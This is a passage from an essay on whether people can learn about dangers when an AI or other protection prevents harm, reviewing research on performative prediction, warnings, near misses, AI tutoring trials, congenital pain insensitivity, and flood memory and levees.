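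Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly a model can go wrong when it learns only from the outcomes its own decisions reveal. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender's model starts out favouring a type that makes up only a tenth of them. The lender accepts only that type, and they all repay. Each time the lender retrains the model on these results, the model gives as much weight as it can to the difference between the types, when the correct weight is zero. The paper's remedy is to set limits on what the missing outcomes could have been and plan for the worst case within them. People could do much the same with acts A and B if they knew roughly how many injuries the AI was stopping.

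Warnings can hide outcomes too. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If the doctors respond and prevent the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found in simulations that such a model can seem to get much worse when it hasn't changed. When its warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent proportion of correct warnings was off by about 65 per cent.

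van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result about models whose stated risks match the observed ones. If the match is equally good before and after doctors start using the model to choose treatments, then either they are treating people as they did before or the changes made no difference to the outcome. A useful warning system should therefore become less accurate, at least on the face of it.

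*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the closest parallel to targeted prevention. Doctors use a score called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of problems such as blood clots, and high blood pressure raises the score. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that lower the patient's blood pressure and risk. If researchers then updated the score using these patients' records, they would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure, because the people who had it were the ones treated.

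Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving a randomly chosen group of patients ordinary care without calculating a score for them, then using their results to update the score. These patients lose the benefit of the score, which is uncomfortable, but the alternative is an inaccurate score for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total loss grows more slowly than the population, and is only about a hundred times larger for a population a thousand times larger. For acts A and B, an AI that otherwise secretly stopped every injury would have to leave 23,500 people per act unprotected, and about 70 of them would be hurt.

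Ansari and colleagues try to avoid withholding warnings by estimating what would have happened without treatment. In simulations, their method recovered the model's true performance. But it assumes that researchers have accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets ill, and Ansari and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption.

The study of predictions that change what they predict is called performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020, though social scientists had discussed the idea for much of the twentieth century. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those pupils.

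Much of this research looks for "stable" models, which still fit the data best after people have responded to their predictions. A stable model can be accurate and still mislead people about the underlying danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. If a risk score predicts 30 per cent, the doctor gives a milder treatment, which makes the risk 30 per cent. The forecast is correct every time, but nobody learns that the untreated risk is 50 per cent. People living under a protective AI could likewise predict accurately what will happen to them without knowing what their actions would do if the AI didn't intervene.

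Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, suggest testing whether a prediction is affecting the outcome by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. They also calculate when there are too few people for this to work. By their formula, if a warning cut a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, 10,000 people in each group would be too few to detect the reduction reliably.

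### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the people who do A are similar to those who do B, that one person's injury does not affect another's, that all injuries are equally bad and happen immediately, and that the AI's behaviour stays the same. It also assumes that people record every injury and attribute it to the right act. In practice, people would usually learn more slowly, especially about delayed harms such as asbestosis.

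The calculation also leaves out what people know from other sources, such as chemistry, which could make learning much faster. It does not cover what people do with the information either. They might ignore a truthful disclosure of a danger, even if they would have taken an accident seriously.

The most important thing the calculation leaves out is the evidence people had before the AI arrived. If they had already recorded 70 injuries from A and B, they would need new evidence only if something relevant had changed. But they would have no such records for an act that somebody invented after the AI arrived.

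## Experiments on learning when harm is prevented

If people reasoned as carefully as a statistician and trusted the AI, they would learn as much from 70 prevented injuries that it truthfully disclosed as from 70 real ones. Psychologists have tested how well ordinary people learn in these ways. In their experiments, people learn about a danger from a warning, from watching someone else, or from taking a risk many times without being harmed, and the researchers compare what they do next. These experiments do not involve a protective AI, but some of them recreate part of the situation. For example, people who get a warning after a long run of safety are in roughly the same position as people who find out that an AI has been secretly preventing harm.

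### Being told and watching others

To study how people learn to fear something, researchers often pair a picture with a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, the picture alone makes people sweat slightly, which researchers measure on the skin. In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared this with two other ways of learning. Some people watched somebody else react to the shocks, and others were told that between one and three shocks would come with a particular face.

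People who had only been told about the shocks reacted to the face when they could see it. The researchers also showed faces very briefly, followed immediately by another image, so that nobody consciously saw them. According to the review *Social modulation of decision-making*, people who had felt the shocks or watched someone else's distress still reacted to the face under these conditions, but people who had only been told about the shocks did not.

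This gives Swinburne some support, since experience seems to produce a quick, automatic reaction that a description does not. But a person deciding whether to eat a toadstool can see it, so a description may be enough to make them avoid it. In a 2012 experiment by Simon Dymond and colleagues, people who had only been told which cue signalled a shock avoided it as often as people who had learned this from experience.

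People can also watch someone suffer and learn little about what to avoid. *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* describes an experiment with 35 pairs of male friends aged 18 to 27. One friend saw two cues, only one of which ever came with a shock, while the other friend watched. All the observers reacted strongly when their friend got a shock. When they later saw the cues themselves, only those who had worked out which one predicted the shock reacted more to it than to the safe one. Even these observers startled more easily than usual at both cues.

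Most earlier experiments of this kind used a recorded film of an actor, so a convincing performance seems to be enough to teach the reaction. Under Swinburne's Principle of Honesty, God could not present such a film as real. Film-makers and safety instructors can stage accidents openly, though viewers who know that nobody was hurt might react less.

People and animals can learn from others' calm as well as from their distress. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* summarises experiments by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook in which some rhesus monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When they later watched a monkey that was afraid of snakes, they acquired less fear than usual, or none. Armita Golkar and Olsson used films to study the same kind of protection against fear in people.

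If an AI secretly neutralised toadstools, people would see many others eat them calmly. If the protection later failed and a few people fell ill, onlookers might be slower to become afraid than people who had never seen anyone eat a toadstool. Disclosing the prevention would at least give them another explanation for the diners' calm. The experiment with the friends also suggests that the explanation should name the cause of the harm, since people who saw the harm but missed its cause learned little about what to avoid.

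### Why experience teaches rare dangers badly

Swinburne thinks that the surest way to know what an action does is to have done it many times. This works well for common results, but most people who take a small risk never see it go wrong. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone each time they do it, a person who does it 50 times has a 95 per cent chance of coming to no harm.

Psychologists compare choices from description, in which people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with choices from experience, in which they try unlabelled options and see what happens. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) let people draw as many samples as they liked from each option before choosing one for real. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) explain in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* that people who read about a rare outcome tend to choose as if it were more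 likely than it is, while those who learn from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely.

Part of the reason is that people who try something only a few times are more likely to see a rare event too rarely than too often. If an event has a one in ten chance of happening and people try ten times, about 35 per cent of them will never see it, 39 per cent will see it once, and 26 per cent will see it more than once. Those who see it too rarely may be reasoning well from an unrepresentative sample, an objection that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar raised to Hertwig and colleagues in 2006. A later meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the main cause of the gap between description and experience, but that some of the gap remained when people had seen representative samples.

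Experience can also override accurate information that people already have. In an experiment by Shafran (2011), people could repeatedly pay a fixed fee to reduce the chance of losing money. They knew the exact odds of each gamble, but Meyer (2012) reports in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* that they acted as if the latest results had changed those odds. They bought more protection against small, frequent losses than against large, rare ones because they saw the small ones happen more often.

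Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, told participants the probability of a hurricane and the size of the loss, and explained that neither would change. Participants then chose whether to buy insurance in each of a series of periods. About 63 per cent behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Most people can apparently use a clear description to make a series of decisions, at least in an online experiment about imaginary houses.

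These findings count against Swinburne's ranking of evidence when he applies it to one person's experience of a rare danger. He could reply that he means everybody's experience together, including that of the few people who were unlucky. Those cases are good evidence, but an individual can learn about most of them only by hearing or reading about them. So for rare dangers, the best evidence available to each person is usually a description.

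### Warnings after a run of safety

Parents, doctors and governments often warn people about something they have already been doing safely for years. Barron, Leider and Stack tested whether such a warning works as well as one that comes at the start. Their participants, mostly students at local universities, chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button paid 13 cents, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance on each press of losing $15.

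Half of the participants read about the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 before they began. The others read the same warning after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true all along. By the second half, everyone had read the warning and made 50 choices, so the order would not matter to an ideal reasoner. The safe results also gave little reason to doubt the warning, since 50 presses of the risky button would probably turn out well even if it was true.

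| Experiment | Participants | Risky choices in the second half, early warning | Risky choices in the second half, late warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see only the result of the button they press | 62 | 44% | About 63% |
| People see the results of both buttons | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| People see both results, and learn of any $15 loss only at the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |

The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in the second and third experiments, but not in the first. Barron and colleagues ran the second because people with an early warning had pressed the risky button less often, and so had seen fewer of its good results. Showing the results of both buttons removed that difference in what people saw. In the first two experiments they also left out the few people who saw the $15 loss, which might have biased the comparison. The third experiment avoided this by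 delaying the bad news, so they could include everyone.

Barron and colleagues estimate that habit accounted for 10 to 30 per cent of the difference. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and the late-warning group had spent 50 rounds pressing the risky button. The rest arose because the late warning influenced people's choices less, and habit then amplified that effect.

In a fourth experiment, 60 people watched the results of both buttons during the first half without making any choices. The timing of the warning made no significant difference. Even people warned early later chose the risky button 77 per cent of the time, far more often than people warned early in the other experiments. Reading a warning and then watching 50 safe results seems to have left them with little fear of the risk.

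The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents a press, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake. To see what people would choose without experience, Barron and colleagues gave 50 others a full written description of both buttons. Only 28 per cent chose the risky button when they had to pick one for all 100 rounds. Another group, who could divide the rounds between the buttons, gave the risky one 24 per cent of them. An early warning therefore seems to bring people closer to what they would choose from a description alone. But this compares separate experiments, and people might reasonably have changed their minds after seeing the gains.

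Use of a stomach drug called cisapride followed a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After American regulators added a severe warning to its label, use fell by 17 per cent among new patients and rose by 2 per cent among existing ones. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are only suggestive. Existing patients may have needed the drug more, and they had some reason to think they tolerated it.

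People who feel familiar with a product are also less likely to notice its warning, remember it or do what it recommends. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. How familiar people feel with a product is not closely related to how much they have used it.

If an AI prevented harm secretly, people would be in the position of the late-warning group. They would have eaten toadstools safely for years before the AI failed or somebody revealed what it had been doing, and accurate information at that point might change their behaviour much less than it should. Their safe experience would also be even less informative than the participants' was, because the AI would have caused the safe outcomes.

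Disclosure from the beginning should do better, but the fourth experiment suggests that people need to make decisions while they are learning. Simulated decisions may be enough. Barron and colleagues cite a study by Julie Downs and colleagues (2004) in which adolescent girls watched an interactive film about sexually transmitted diseases that paused for them to choose what they would do. The film reduced risky behaviour and infections more than a book with the same information did. A protective AI could similarly ask the diner to decide whether to eat the toadstool, then show what would have happened.

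### Near misses and prevented losses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. When a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment, residents learn that hurricanes come close, but they also see another one do no damage. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers and organisations tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, even though the outcome was partly luck.

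*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) looked for the same reaction to natural disasters. The study compared people who had had a near miss with people who had not, among both the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* summarises the results. Among both the public and the experts, people who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less flood insurance than people without a near miss, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane by luck were also less willing to evacuate when another approached.

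The results for experts are especially worrying because experts presumably understood that a lucky escape does not make the next flood less likely. Dillon commented that people may accept that chance was involved and still come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Later work by the same three researchers found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, because the house or city seems able to withstand the hazard. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how nearly the disaster happened, often because there is some sign of the harm it could have done, and they are more likely to take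 precautions next time.

Dillon thinks these interpretations mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, not how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the probability will do little to correct a false sense of security. Officials would do better to describe what the storm would have done.

Real evacuations have not always followed this pattern. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had prepared for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm had only a minor effect on whether they decided to leave. People facing a real storm can use new forecasts and see what their neighbours are doing, as well as remember the last storm.

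Meyer studied losses that people had prevented themselves. He begins with a simple model of a householder who can pay for storm shutters each year. The shutters prevent all damage, and storms are common enough that paying every year is the best policy. If the householder learns only by trial and error, the chance of buying shutters in year t is

P(t) = α × P(t − 1) + (1 − α) × x(t − 1)

Here α measures how slowly the householder's habits change, and x measures how much the previous year encouraged buying shutters. After a storm, x is 1. After a quiet year it is a smaller number, d, which depends on how strongly the householder imagines the damage a storm could have done. In Meyer's example, a storm comes one year in five, α is 0.6 and d is 0.2. The householder buys shutters in only about 36 per cent of years. A storm raises the chance from 36 to 62 per cent, and two quiet years lower it to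 35 per cent.

If imagined losses were as persuasive as real ones, d would be 1 and the householder would eventually buy shutters every year. If instead an AI prevents all storm damage, and a storm without damage encourages the householder no more than a quiet year does, then x is always 0.2 and the householder eventually buys shutters one year in five.

Meyer ran two experiments to test whether people learn this way, and paid participants according to how well they did. In the first, participants decided how much to spend on protection as hurricanes threatened. They spent more after a loss and less after a period without one. It made no difference whether they had avoided losses because no storm came or because their protection worked. Meyer calls this the "censoring effect" of protection, meaning that the better protection works, the harder it is to see the need for it.

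In the second experiment, people made lasting improvements to imaginary homes. Because each improvement stayed in place, they eventually had much more protection, but still less than would have minimised their expected losses. They reached that level only after several avoidable losses.

These results are discouraging for disclosed prevention. Meyer's participants knew that a storm had come and that the shutters had held, which is most of the information a disclosure would provide, and they made little use of it. Meyer argues that people learn from a prevented loss only if they can imagine it vividly. An AI could help by describing the damage in detail. Dillon's distinction suggests that telling someone "You would have spent tonight in hospital" would encourage more caution than "You ate a poisonous toadstool and came to no harm", although both are true.

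Someone whom a reliable AI has saved a thousand times has good reason to expect to be saved again, unlike a householder who has escaped harm by luck. People who took fewer precautions under a protective AI might therefore still know exactly how dangerous toadstools are. The experiments measured whether people bought insurance or left town, and someone who knew the danger but expected to be rescued would make the same choices as someone who had forgotten it.

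### Chatbots that remove mistakes

An AI can also cut off feedback by doing people's work correctly for them, so they never see what their own attempt would have led to. Researchers have begun to test how this affects learning, mostly with chatbots.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest such trials, run at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* describes the design. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised without AI, some could use GPT-4, which would give them the answer, and others could use a tutoring version that gave hints instead. All then took a test without AI.

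During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than students without AI, and students with the tutor solved 127 per cent more. On the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The tutor prevented the harm, but students' better results in practice did not make them better at solving problems by themselves.

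Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, even high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned. Without getting answers wrong, they had less reason to notice what they did not know.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who already programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

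People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 per cent of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent. This is a large effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores varied). The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

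In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings in the later studies.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other trials, which have had mixed results. Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 people help from ChatGPT with an essay. Their essays improved, but the researchers detected no difference in learning between them and the others. In a set of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but then lowered their performance when they worked alone by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

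Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall effect. In their supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, even though nobody could use it during the test. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

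### Whether errors do the teaching

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more partly because they made mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People had to understand Trio to fix some of the errors. For example, one warning appears only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio's functions run.

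This is plausible, but the way people used the assistant complicates it. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
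| It wrote code, then they asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| They asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The people who asked only about concepts did well, and they resolved many errors on their own. But the best average score belonged to two people who let the assistant write the code first and then questioned it until they understood. People who used the assistant to find and fix their problems scored worst. Encountering an error seems to have helped them little when they passed it straight to the AI.

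The twelve people in the three better-scoring groups averaged about 69 per cent. Judging from these figures and the overall gap, people without AI averaged about 66 per cent. AI users who tried to understand the code therefore seem to have learned roughly as much as people who had no AI.

Mental effort may explain these results better than errors do. Fixing an error takes effort, and so does reading an explanation closely enough to ask about it. Bastani and colleagues' tutor fits this account because its hints left students with some of the work. But activity alone was not enough, since programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in and did no better on the quiz.

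The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Self-selection also affects Contractor and Reyes' comparison between people who asked for explanations and people who asked for text. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* classes both trials as experiments that randomise who gets AI but only observe how people use it. To find out whether encountering errors itself affects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to encounter or avoid them, while giving both groups the same explanations.

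When an AI discloses that it is preventing harm, the trials suggest that it should give reasons and leave people something to work out. A diner who has to work out from the gills and stem why a toadstool is poisonous would probably be better at recognising the next one than a diner who is just given the answer, "Do not eat this".

### From exercises to injuries

Researchers cannot ethically injure one group of people and protect another, so the stakes in all these experiments were low. Barron and colleagues' participants risked $15, and the people in the fear experiments risked a mild shock. A person might ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 but still worry about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. People also learn about serious dangers through family, law and professional training, which can remind them of warnings they would have forgotten on their own.

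The experiments were short too. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, and Bastani and colleagues' covered four lessons. Microsoft (2025) noted that there were still no long-term data on how generative AI affects learning. A one-hour experiment can't show whether people would adapt to an assistant over several years or gradually stop trying to understand what it does. The assistants in both trials are also old by current standards. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that complete whole tasks with little human involvement to harm learning more.

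The mistakes in the AI trials were also harmless. A student got a sum wrong or a programmer's code failed to run, and they lost only some time. If such mistakes prove essential for learning, a protective AI could still allow them while preventing every serious injury. Swinburne would need evidence that people learn something from injuries that they cannot learn from failed exercises, simulated decisions or well-explained warnings. The automatic reaction that Olsson and Phelps found is one candidate, but people acquired it from watching someone else's distress as well as from feeling shocks themselves, and the shocks were mild.

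## Patients, communities and professions shielded from harm

Some people already lack a kind of harmful feedback that most others have had. A few cannot feel pain. Far more live behind flood defences or have never seen a child with measles, and some doctors now work with software that points out what they might have missed. Nobody assigned these people to their circumstances at random, so their differences from everyone else usually have more than one possible explanation. But the harms are serious, and researchers can follow the effects for years or centuries.

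### Injuries without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited conditions, feel little or no pain when injured. In one form they also cannot sweat or sense temperature. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy who showed no sign of pain when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body at 15 months. He also bit himself and knocked his head, and he fractured his skull several times.

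*Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis* describes a five-year-old girl and her two-year-old brother. They began chewing their fingers when their teeth came in, and they bit off the tips of their tongues. Their doctor suggested removing all their teeth, but their parents refused. Mughal and Farhat (2021), in *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, report on a one-year-old boy who had several fractures and never cried, so his parents at first seemed careless.

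Small children who can feel pain also bite themselves, and presumably stop because it hurts. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* reports that patients inflict many of their own wounds out of curiosity. These cases suggest that toddlers learn things from pain that nobody could yet explain to them.

Case reports probably make the condition look more dangerous than it usually is, because doctors tend to write about the worst injuries. Some forms affect children's intellectual development, so a few of these patients might have been slow to learn from pain as well.

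Pain also lets people know that something is damaging them now. One nine-year-old girl's elbow had been deformed for five years and her ankle for three months, and neither hurt. She could have known that walking on a broken ankle is harmful without realising anything was wrong with hers. Her injuries are therefore weaker evidence about knowledge of consequences than they first appear.

Adults who feel little pain can get hurt even when they know the dangers. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on why learning systems need feedback they cannot ignore, mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels very little pain because of genetic mutations. She regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework. Her unusual forgetfulness may be part of the explanation, but a forgetful person who felt pain normally would still pull her hand away from a hot stove.

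Patients have to make up for the missing pain with deliberate checks and what other people tell them. Parents and doctors have to do this for the youngest children. Pant, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) say in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* that early diagnosis and care from several kinds of specialist help prevent severe injuries. Older patients can learn from descriptions, and some evidence suggests that they learn a great deal this way.

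### Judging pain that one has never felt

Swinburne thinks that people know best what a burn feels like if they have had one. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested something close to this by asking people with congenital insensitivity to pain to judge how much other people were suffering. The researchers compared them with people who could feel pain normally, using three kinds of evidence:

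- When they read or heard descriptions of painful situations, the patients gave much the same ratings as the comparison group.
- When they saw faces, they were about as likely to infer that someone was in pain.
- When they watched videos of injuries in which the victim's reaction could not be seen or heard, they rated the pain significantly lower, and their ratings varied more. They also found the videos less upsetting.

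The first result counts against any strong version of Swinburne's claim. The patients had felt hardly any pain, yet they knew which events hurt and roughly how much. They must have learned most of this from other people's words and reactions. Swinburne allows for some learning of this kind, but the patients learned enough to match people who had felt pain, at least when somebody described the situation.

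The results from the videos give Swinburne's argument more support. When there was no scream or grimace, people who had never felt pain were more likely to underestimate it. This matters for moral choice because people often have to judge how much an action will hurt before anyone has reacted to it, as when someone is about to slam a door on another person's fingers.

Patients who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who do not experience pain normally can still recognise it in others and feel for them, but may greatly underestimate it unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

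A later brain-imaging study by the same group is consistent with this. According to the review *Walking a fine line*, some of the brain regions that respond to seeing others in pain were active in both patients and healthy volunteers. The British Psychological Society reports that the more empathetic patients showed more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. The researchers suggested that patients were working out what the person in pain must be feeling because they could not simulate the sensation.

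Ratings cannot show whether the patients knew what pain is like. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and rank them correctly without seeing the colour, and a patient might similarly learn that a burn deserves an eight out of ten. If Swinburne means only that such a person would be missing something, he is surely right. But the patient would still know enough to see that burning someone is seriously wrong. The patients had also missed out on minor pains such as stubbed toes, so their case is much more extreme than that of people who avoid only serious harm.

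### Paul Brand's artificial pain

Leprosy can destroy the nerves in people's hands and feet, so many patients lose their sense of pain there. According to the International Leprosy Association, Paul Brand, a British surgeon who worked with leprosy patients in India, showed that the damage to their fingers and toes came from injuries and infections they failed to notice because nothing hurt. People had previously thought that the disease itself made fingers and toes rot away.

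WORLD's *Thanking God for the blessing of pain* gives an example from a woman whose mother was a leprosy patient of Brand's. The mother once put her hands into washing-up water so hot that her rubber gloves melted onto her fingers. Another time she cut a tendon on a crystal vase and realised only when she saw blood in the sink. She presumably knew that near-boiling water burns and broken glass cuts, but she had no sign that she was being injured.

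Brand and his colleagues spent years trying to give patients an artificial sign of danger. They built gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer when either became too high. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises Brand's own account in *The Gift of Pain*, patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on with the job had an immediate benefit. The researchers then added an electric shock, but Brand saw patients switch the device off, do the dangerous thing, and switch it back on.

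These patients switched the device off because they knew exactly which action would set it off, and in most cases they must have known why, so they did not need to learn anything. They lacked a reason to stop that they could not put off. Someone with normal sensation who grips a hot pan would also often prefer to finish pouring, but the pain makes that very difficult.

The story is limited evidence because it is one surgeon's recollection, with no comparison group, and patients might have trusted a more reliable or comfortable device. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a later glove that tracks pressure and temperature, which a hospital in New Delhi was then testing. Even a better glove would leave the patient to decide whether to put down the mug.

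Modern leprosy care relies more on routine than on alarms. The American health agency HRSA warns that a patient with an ulcer on the sole of the foot will typically walk into the clinic without a limp. It tells patients, relatives and health workers to check the feet daily, by sight and touch, for signs of injury. These checks find damage after it has happened, so they protect less well than pain does. But patients don't have to interrupt a job to do them, so the habit may be easier to keep than obeying an alarm.

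### How long communities remember a flood

Someone who has lost a house in a flood remembers that rivers are dangerous, but their grandchildren know it only from stories. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tested whether the stories were enough by looking at where people in the Czech lands founded 1,293 towns and villages.

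Fanta and colleagues picked seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. For each flood, they measured how high above the nearest river or stream people built in the 25 years before it and in the generations after it. In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years they built about as low as before the flood, and there was no significant change in the two generations after that. The researchers conclude that a community remembers a great flood for as long as eyewitnesses are alive, and that chronicles did little to change where people built.

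This is some of the best evidence that testimony loses its influence over time, because it concerns real life-and-death decisions and the pattern comes from seven floods. It also fits Swinburne's remarks about householders and the burglary next door.

But the study measures where people built, not what they remembered. As Fanta and colleagues acknowledge, people might have known about the danger and accepted it, because water was useful every day while a catastrophic flood came perhaps once in several generations. Safe land may also have been scarcer for the second generation, particularly in later centuries when the population was growing. And the data don't show which generation judged the risk correctly. The first might have overreacted to a disaster that was unlikely to recur in their lifetimes, and their children might have been more sensible.

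Other results are harder to explain by forgetting alone. The researchers used the rest of the country as a comparison area, but people there moved uphill after the Vltava floods even more than people in the river's own basin did. Many of the floods struck both areas, which may explain this result but also leaves the study without a group that had no flood to remember. The share of new settlements inside flood zones, as opposed to their height above the water, did not differ significantly before and after floods overall. Over the centuries, people in the Vltava basin built higher and higher after each flood. They may have passed on some knowledge of the floods, or later settlers may just have been moving into hillier country.

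How often people see floods seems to affect what they learn from them. *Fine-scale human–flood relationships in the Congo Basin* reports that residents of a reserve could name the bad flood years of 1977, 2000, 2011 and 2020, and some expected a bad flood about every ten years. Northern villagers often remembered that the state sent mattresses, rice and oil during the 1977 flood. Southern villagers, who were harder for officials to reach, did not mention that year. *Social Memory in the Mekong's Changing Floodscapes* finds that farmers in the Mekong delta, where the river floods seasonally, use their memory of earlier floods to decide what to raise. People in both places remember small and moderate floods well, but they may not be prepared for an extreme one. The Congo villagers, for example, had not started to build on stilts.

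Physical reminders may help communities remember floods where they are rare. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in two years, of which only the Magdalena Flood survived in public memory. One suggested reason is that German towns put flood marks and plaques for it on prominent buildings, while nobody in Prague did so for the Candlemas Flood. Chroniclers may also have exaggerated the Magdalena Flood, or people may have thought of later floods as part of the same disaster. Remembering a flood's name also doesn't show that people kept their houses out of its path.

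### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the ordinary floods that would remind people of the danger, but the largest floods can still go over it or break through. The American geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on low ground, so they have more to lose when the defences fail. Geographers call this the levee effect.

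In 2012 Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf published a survey of people in a new housing development behind a levee in Stockton, California. Most had university degrees, and their incomes were fairly high, but they did not understand that their homes could flood. American rules contributed to the misunderstanding. If engineers certify that a levee will hold back a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the land behind it is no longer officially flood plain, and the government does not require homeowners there to buy flood insurance. But a larger flood is still possible, and a 1 per cent annual risk amounts to about 26 per cent over a 30-year mortgage.

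The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the levee made people less aware of their risk. People on unprotected flood plains often know little about their risk too, and residents of a new development had no memory of local floods to lose. Their ignorance seems to come more from poor disclosure than from forgetting, since engineers knew about the remaining danger and the official map left it out.

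People also have good reasons to build behind levees. The land is safer than it was, and it may be close to jobs. A household that understood the risk and moved in anyway would still add to the levee effect.

### When a disease disappears

Vaccination has made measles so rare in rich countries that most parents there have never seen a case. They may well think it less dangerous than their grandparents did. In 2014, a World Health Organization working group on reluctance to vaccinate called this problem complacency. The group distinguished it from a lack of confidence in vaccines or the people who provide them, and from inconvenience, such as a clinic that is too far away or too expensive.

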